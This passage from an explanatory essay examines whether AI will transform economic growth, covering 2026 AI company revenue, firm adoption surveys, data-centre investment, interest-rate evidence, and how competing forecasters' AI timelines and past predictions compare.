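That comparison works better for restrictions on training than for rules about who may do a job. A country doesn't need a worldwide agreement to require a human doctor, judge or teacher. If such rules covered 10% of today's spending, the formula with an elasticity of 0.5 would limit the gain to tenfold. The limit would be a hundredfold if workers and machines from the rest of the economy could move into the protected jobs. Unreliable AI would have the same effect if people had to supervise it. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth might not happen if a quarter of tasks still needed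 people and the elasticity were as low as one third. However, countries with looser rules would grow faster and put pressure on others to relax theirs.

People may also prefer that humans do certain work, however good the machines become. Few fans would pay to watch robots play football, and many parents would refuse to leave a small child with a robot. Bayesian Investor replies that an economy can expand without automating such work, because robots can build factories, power plants and more robots without kindergarten teachers.

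That reply is right about physical production but not necessarily about GDP, which counts goods and services at their prices. If machine-made goods became almost free and people spent most of their money on live sport, childcare and each other's company, measured growth would fall towards the slow rate at which those services improve. But if people keep finding expensive new uses for machine-made products, such as extending life or travelling in space, those products will keep a large share of spending, and growth can stay high for longer.

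## How quickly the economy is taking AI up

AI can only speed up growth once people use it for a large share of their work. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together selling AI at a rate of about $130 billion a year, more than four times the rate in January. But in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives around the start of the year, about nine in ten had seen no effect from AI on their firms' productivity. So far, building data centres has probably added more to measured growth than using AI has.

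### Revenue

AI companies usually quote a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The table shows the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Period | Start | End | Growth, as a yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion | $105 billion | 7.5 times |
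| August to October 2026 | $105 billion | $131 billion | 2.5 to 3 times |

The first three rows come from You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*. The last row adds two newer figures. Anthropic reported about $81 billion for the end of October, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. OpenAI was at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

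Run rates are rough measures of revenue. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions, so one strong month raises the figure a lot. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Estimates for the same date also differ. In late July, Axios (2026) reported a combined figure of about $120 billion, well above You and Bye's estimate.

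Revenue actually earned is more reliable. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $17 billion, and OpenAI told investors it had earned $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Together that is $108 billion at a yearly rate, and each company's revenue had grown by nearly 50% in three months.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has slowed, though, from 144% to 47% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and the company warns investors that its run rate will grow more slowly, possibly much more slowly. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so use grew faster than revenue. OpenAI is in a weaker position, with a run rate about 20% below its own expectations, partly because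 many users disliked GPT-6.2.

You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused a temporary spurt of growth when they became good enough for everyday work in late 2025. There was a similar spurt after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then about threefold in 2024. Fast growth could continue for as long as the models keep improving if each new ability attracts new customers, but it will slow despite improvements if most of the customers who want AI already have it.

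### When revenue would show in world output

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the two companies' revenue is about 0.1% of it. World growth varies from year to year, so suppose AI would have to add half a percentage point to stand out. Half a per cent of $120 trillion is $600 billion, and revenue would have to rise by that much within a single year. If revenue is multiplied by *g* each year, this happens once

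revenue at the start of the year ≥ $600 billion / (*g* − 1)

The threshold is $300 billion if revenue triples every year, $600 billion if it doubles, and $1.2 trillion if it grows by 50%. The next table starts from $131 billion in November 2026.

| Yearly growth | Revenue in November 2028 | Revenue in November 2030 | First year in which AI adds half a point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | $1.2 trillion | $10.6 trillion | To November 2028 |
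| 2 times | $520 billion | $2.1 trillion | To November 2030 |
| 1.5 times | $290 billion | $660 billion | To November 2033 |

If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's entire world output in a little over six years. When You and Bye did a similar calculation, they called it very naive, but growth at this pace must still either end soon or transform the economy.

Extrapolations of revenue have already proved too low for Anthropic and too high for OpenAI. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that revenue was growing about 10-fold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue then grew ninefold in ten months, equivalent to about 14-fold a year, while OpenAI's grew only about 2.6-fold a year.

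Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output. When a company pays for AI instead of a freelancer, AI revenue rises but total output may not. But customers often gain more than they pay. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel argued that most of the value from AI models goes to users. If so, economic growth could rise before revenue reaches these thresholds.

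### How many firms use AI, and how much

The best international evidence comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through central bank panels. On average, 69% of firms used some form of AI, broadly defined to include robotics and image processing. The share ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. Only 41% of firms used language models to produce text.

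The US Census Bureau put the share of firms using AI at 18% in December 2025. TechInformed, reporting on a Federal Reserve note, gives an estimate of 78% when firms are weighted by how many people they employ. Part of the gap arises because the Census figure counts small firms equally with large ones. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but only 27% of employment. For both figures to be right, nearly every larger firm would have to use AI. This is possible, but differences in what the surveys asked probably explain some of the gap too.

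Most people at these firms spend little time using AI. Executives averaged 1.5 hours a week and American employees about 1.8, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. But use is rising quickly. Among British executives, use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, and the share who never used AI at work fell from 45% to 25%.

### Productivity and jobs

Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives how AI had changed their firms' sales per employee over the previous three years. The average answer was a gain of 0.29%, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. That is too small to detect in national statistics, where productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next.

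The time people spend using AI suggests a larger gain. Suppose AI lets an employee do in 1.8 hours a week what used to take 2.7 (an invented saving of one third). That frees 0.9 hours, a little over 2% of working time. But this raises sales per employee only if the employee uses the time to produce something customers buy, or if the firm manages with fewer people. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found a similar gap, which they think probably reflects a delay before the gains reach revenue. They describe adoption as widespread but shallow, with most firms mainly buying subscriptions.

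Executives in the four-country survey expect more from the next three years, predicting that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% on average and by 2.3% in the United States. Both figures are well above Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over ten years, although his is for total factor productivity. They are still far below what an economic transformation would require.

The survey could easily have missed a transformation. Its highest answer was "more than 5%", which was counted as 7.5%, so an executive who expected productivity to double would have counted the same as one who expected a 7.5% gain. The survey also ended in January, before the two companies' revenue more than quadrupled. The executives had accurately forecast their own sales and hiring in the past, but only a year ahead and in fairly ordinary conditions.

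More than 90% of the executives reported no effect on employment. The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that generative AI had reduced employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by 16% in the most exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones. They adjusted for anything that affected all jobs at the same firm, such as a company-wide cutback. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark up to 2024.

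These findings can all be true. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce (an assumed figure), losing 16% of those jobs reduces total employment by only about 0.3%. Firms can also shrink by hiring less, which hurts people looking for a first job more than existing staff. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought about two-thirds of the cut would come from reduced hiring. For now, there is much stronger evidence of a real problem for some new graduates than of general job losses.

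### Growth from building and growth from using

Building data centres can raise GDP even if nobody finds the finished AI useful, because the construction, equipment and installation that companies pay for count as output. Using AI adds to GDP only when firms produce more or better goods and services with it.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made capital investments of $412 billion in 2025, equal to 1.31% of US GDP, according to TechInformed. Their contribution to growth depends on the increase in investment rather than the total. If investment rose by 70%, the recent trend, it was about $242 billion in 2024, and the increase of $170 billion was 0.54% of GDP, or about a quarter of normal American growth of 2%.

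The true contribution was probably smaller. Some of the money paid for data centres abroad, and many of the chips were imports, which GDP excludes. If half the increase went abroad, these companies added about 0.27 points. Other companies invested too, but Patel's claim on the podcast that AI infrastructure made up most of American growth late in 2025 still looks too strong for the year as a whole. It could be true of a short period of weak growth.

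Investment in AI should add more to growth in 2026. Analysts expected the biggest cloud companies to invest $777 billion that year, and the increase from the year before is worth about 1.1% of GDP before subtracting imports and foreign projects. Even after a large deduction, this is several times the 0.1 points a year that executives attributed to using AI. But if investment levels off at $1.2 trillion after 2027, as analysts forecast, it will stop adding to growth despite being larger than ever, and AI can then raise growth only through the work it does.

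### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect widespread adoption of AI to take decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates three stages: researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up adoption, because adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits, organisations and laws.

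The main historical example is electricity. At first, factories often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This required new buildings, new training and managers who understood what had become possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals can't learn everything about a diagnostic system from a benchmark, so they have to test it on a few patients before trusting it with many. Makers of self-driving cars likewise had to gain experience on real roads and expand one city at a time.

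They also doubt that people are adopting AI unusually fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, a level personal computers took much longer to reach. But computers cost thousands of dollars, while chatbots are available for free, and most people used generative AI so rarely that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

The 2026 data partly support them. Most firms use AI but few report gains, as one would expect if reorganising work takes longer than buying software. The share of working hours that involve AI is rising, however. American employees reported 4.5% in December 2025, already above the top of the earlier range, though the surveys measured use differently.

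### Can AI do the work of adoption?

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can do some of the work of fitting itself into a company, such as connecting old databases, rewriting software, converting records and writing training material. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner goes further and expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company can give an account and instructions, much as it would a new employee, without redesigning its systems first. On this view, adoption is slow mainly because today's products take so much human effort to make useful, and better models will remove that obstacle.

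The supply of AI agents could grow very quickly too. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using leading models, as Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief*. Running nonstop, those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Epoch AI considers demand for that many agents an open question.

Revenue since 2025 is the best evidence for this reply. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, so the growth isn't limited to a few enthusiastic technology companies. But coding agents drove much of that growth, and programming is unusually easy to change. Programmers can try a new tool the same day, test its output and undo its mistakes, usually without a regulator's approval.

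In a hospital, an AI agent could speed up only part of the work of adopting AI. It could write the software that connects a diagnostic model to patient records and prepare the application for approval, perhaps in days instead of months. But it could not make the regulator accept the evidence, decide who pays when a patient is harmed, or shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. If technical work takes up eight months of a three-year project, removing all of it still leaves 28 months.

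Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that adoption will be slow in medicine, law and government, but too pessimistic about office work that firms can change without permission. New firms could avoid much of the delay, because they can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older firms. How much this would speed up the whole economy depends on how much spending is in fields that new firms can enter freely.

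### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets provide another kind of evidence, because investors have money at stake on the future. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which grew out of a 2023 essay. If people expect AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates (rates minus inflation) should be high today.

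People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing push rates up. A standard equation for this is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

*Impatience* is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. θ (theta) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With 1% impatience and θ equal to 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of about 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives about 31%.

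Fear of extinction has the same effect, because people who don't expect to be alive have little reason to save. The test therefore covers both good and catastrophic outcomes. Chow and colleagues prefer it to looking at share prices, which could move either way. Fast growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today.

The 2023 essay "AGI and the EMH" concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2% in 2025, an ordinary rate by historical standards. Even twice that rate would be far below what the equation gives if investors were sure that explosive growth would start by about 2030.

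Few people are sure, though, and the test is much weaker when investors think transformative AI is only a possibility. Suppose growth stays at 2% for four years and then either stays there or jumps to 30%. The table shows the real rate on a ten-year bond for different probabilities of the jump, using the same values as above.

| Chance of explosive growth | Ten-year real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
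| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 8.1% |
| 100% | 19.2% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds less than one percentage point to real interest rates. Bonds are worth most to their owners when growth is disappointing and money is scarcer, so the ordinary future affects bond prices more than the explosive one. Real rates also move by more than that for other reasons, as when the ten-year rate rose from about −1% in 2021 to over 2% in 2023, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation. Today's rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth by 2030, but poor evidence that they consider it unlikely.

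Other effects of AI can also make interest rates harder to interpret. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete for savings, which pushes rates up whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If most of the gains go to a small group, everyone else's consumption could barely grow. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US rates typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In their simple model, this means investors came to expect slower consumption growth or saw extreme outcomes as less likely.

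Markets may also be wrong. Someone who expects explosive growth could borrow at today's low rates or bet against long-term bonds, but would have to keep paying for the bet until other investors agreed. The winnings would matter less if AI made everyone rich and would be worthless if it killed everyone. Investors who believe in transformative AI therefore have limited reason to push rates to the level the equation predicts.

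## Where forecasters disagree and how their forecasts have done

Forecasters place the arrival of powerful AI anywhere from 2027 to 2116. Much of that range exists because they are forecasting different events, from an AI that writes a company's code to machines that can do every job. The largest remaining disagreement is about whether AI research can speed itself up. In recent years most groups have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, in mathematics and in revenue. Like almost everyone else, they correctly predicted that output and jobs would change little by 2026.

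### Current forecasts

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each forecast when the automated coder would arrive. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they published new forecasts for two systems more capable than the automated coder. A company with a *superhuman AI researcher* would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

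Two forecasts come from podcast interviews. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. Later that month, Daniel Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

The rest come from surveys. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives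 the medians from the group's 2023 survey.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 (80% range January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Median January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | Median January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
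| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
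| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, as LEAP defines it | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as LEAP defines it | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

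Christiano and the AI Futures Project both assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments paused development in 2027, missed dates would not show that these forecasters were wrong about the technology.

### How much the choice of event matters

The AI researchers' two medians are 69 years apart in the same survey. People seem to give much later dates when they picture whole occupations than when they picture tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labour requires companies to deploy AI as well as build it, but that can't be the main reason, because both questions asked when such machines could be built, not when employers would use them. The RAND report also notes that wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

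LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding too. A commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and moves the overall median to about 2057.

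The same panel was much less cautious on a question closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it about 32%. Averages are more sensitive than medians to a few very high answers, which may explain part of the difference from the 20%. But forecasters can also consistently expect AI to transform the world before it can do every office job. Read alone, the panel's "AGI in 2050" forecast makes transformative AI seem much further away than its other answer implies.

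Forecasters also disagree when they are forecasting the same event. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland use the same definition of the automated coder and the same model, yet their medians span 26 months and their 90th percentiles span 40 years. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

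Kokotajlo and Erdil also gave different probabilities for the same event, but both agreed that the gap wasn't huge and that society needs a plan at either probability. Evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an intelligence explosion as in one that isn't would move Erdil from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (even odds). Christiano is probably closer to Kokotajlo. If his one-in-three chance stayed the same for a second year, the chance over two years would be 1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56%.

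### Forecasters who read one another

Most of November's early dates rely on the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz describes many people, including the AI Futures Project and Christiano, revising their forecasts in response to METR's report on Anthropic. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, many of these dates should move later together.

Forecasters also draw on each other's judgments. In August, Kokotajlo adjusted one of his inputs partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Patel interviewed both Christiano and Kokotajlo in November.

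Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a crowd. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure) are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which they call independent. Although the methods differ, this overstates the case because the people who answer surveys and bet on markets can read the models, and everyone sees the same new AI systems.

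Someone who trusts a single expert's range will tend to be overconfident, even if that expert is honest about being unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's expert forecasts came from uncertainty within each person's answers, and the other half from disagreement between people. If that variation is measured as variance, a typical expert's range is about 30% narrower than the range for the whole panel.

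### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Erdil expects AI to keep improving, and by the end of 2027 he expects it to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he doubts the *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of outside data.

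The feedback would have to continue for many orders of magnitude before running out. Erdil describes the result as roughly ten years of progress in six months. He told Patel that the evidence justifies a 10 to 20% chance of this happening within the next three years.

Ten years of progress in six months would be 20 times the normal pace, and METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at about twice its old pace. Erdil can accept METR's estimate and still think an explosion unlikely, because the pace would have to rise another tenfold. The estimates of whether the feedback can sustain itself also support his caution, since most of their ranges include values too low to sustain it.

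If software can't speed itself up that much, AI will keep needing more chips and more data. Both take time and money, so his median of 2040 for full automation is consistent with his doubts about an explosion. Full automation also includes physical work, which covers much more than folding laundry.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027, though he allows for 2028 or 2029. He then expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and today's weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly. One of these is that models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. This reply addresses Erdil's central argument, because a fixed supply of data would hardly matter if automated researchers found a way for models to learn from as few examples as people need. But nobody knows whether they could find one without many large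 experiments, which need chips.

Erdil has probably become much more confident since 2023 that automation will come soon. That year, he and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. He now gives full automation even odds by 2040. The two forecasts could be consistent, because the older one also required explosive growth. They would match if, for example, he now thought full automation 90% likely this century but explosive growth only 55% likely to follow it. But 55% is low for someone who had argued that most objections to explosive growth would probably fail.

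### Where in the argument they disagree

Forecasters still disagree about four parts of the argument: how fast compute will grow after 2028, how well benchmark results carry over to messy work, how much AI will speed up AI research, and how much bottlenecks will limit the effect on the economy.

Compute after 2028 matters most to people who think the threshold could be far away. Lifland gives a 40% chance that the automated coder will arrive between June 2027 and January 2030, or about 15 percentage points a year. He spreads the next 40% over the following four decades, or about one point a year. Assuming that compute grows quickly until about 2030 and slowly afterwards would produce a similar distribution. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that the automated coder will arrive by April 2030, so such a slowdown would barely change his forecast.

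LEAP's late date for AGI seems to come from doubts about how well AI will handle messy work. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups therefore expected AGI about twenty years after that milestone. AI has probably reached the milestone already, because a 40-hour horizon at 50% success normally means about eight hours at 80%. This should alarm anyone who expects success on software tasks to carry over quickly to other office work, but those who share the panel's doubts could make their AGI date only a few years earlier. The AI Futures Project, at the other extreme, thinks AI that can do all white-collar work could arrive within months of a superhuman AI researcher.

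Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about the research loop, and METR's report shows how little even specialists knew about its strength. The AI Futures Project interpreted the report as showing that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the project's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. The forecasters tried to work out what their model had got wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

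They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. A surprise that large is a good reason to expect faster progress, but also a reason to trust the corrected model less. Mowshowitz accepts much of the evidence but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

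Christiano, Kokotajlo and Patel are predicting what AI will be able to do, and almost none of the early dates is a forecast of economic growth. A reader could accept all three forecasters' dates and still think, with Jones and Tonetti, that tasks only people can do will hold growth back for decades. Conversely, Erdil expects automation later than Kokotajlo does, but his work with Besiroglu is among the strongest arguments that full automation would make growth explode.

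### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks.

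| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Experts assigned the actual results 2 to 3.5 times the probability that superforecasters did. The three results are not independent, because one advance in language models can raise all the scores.

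The pattern continued in LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

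Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he scored his own and other people's predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. The people who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, whose predictions for the next six months tended to take six to eighteen months to come true.

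| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most groups) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

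Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly over the period. AI solved one within a year. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027 because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

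Todd also explains why his numbers were too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully understood how progress looks on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years, but someone who adds two points every six months would expect 10%.

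The first of these reasons limits what we can conclude from the record. Many groups made the same mistake about the same change in trend, so their misses are closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones, and they don't show that forecasters will always underestimate the pace of progress. If growth in compute slows around 2028, people who have learned to trust the fast trend could overestimate it.

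Some forecasters have done better. At the start of 2025, the group AI Digest surveyed people on how AI would progress that year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, about half of the questions covered benchmarks related to automating AI research, and the rest covered effects such as revenue, cyberattacks and public opinion. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

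### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* looked extreme when it appeared in April 2025, but it has been one of the more accurate forecasts so far. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the superintelligence that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

Some developments have come faster than *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd points out that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their calculation relies on METR's estimate for a single company. It doesn't contradict the August figure, which covers many kinds of prediction.

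Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write the scenario they were scoring, so an outsider might have scored it more strictly. The scenario's easiest predictions also came first. More capable agents and higher revenue continued existing trends. Its boldest claim, that automated research leads to superintelligence within months, hasn't yet been tested.

The same team's dates have been much less stable than its record suggests. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, partly because he had shortened his estimate of how fast time horizons double from 5.5 months to four, as AI Futures Project explained at the time. By August it was November 2027, about two years earlier than at the start of the year. In 2025, Lifland had moved his median for AGI two years later after criticism of an earlier model. Both changes were reasonable responses to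 evidence, but they show that a few months of new results can move these dates by years.

### What the record leaves open about the economy

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on output and employment by 2026, and they were right. Todd, for example, wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". But we can't use this result to judge whose view of growth is correct, because even explosive growth could start slowly.

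A good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't carry over to forecasting the economy either, because the two need different methods. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), Nardo reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical predictions mostly came true. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the record Epoch AI used in its analysis that year. His predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed.

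Nardo's explanation is that people could forecast AI's abilities well by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Politics has no such trends to extend, and those in the economy are misleading. American growth has followed a trend of about 2% a year for 150 years, and the question is whether AI will break it. Answering that requires forecasting regulation and people's preferences, and nobody has much of a record at either yet.

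For the same reason, superforecasters' poor predictions of AI benchmark results are only weak evidence against their views on adoption. They earned their reputation by predicting world events, which resemble regulation and business decisions more than mathematics tests do.

AI revenue is the closest thing so far to an economic test. Superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion for the end of 2026 was too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies now looks too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $131 billion in November. But the two forecasts differ by only about 0.1% of world output, which is far too little to show who is right about growth.
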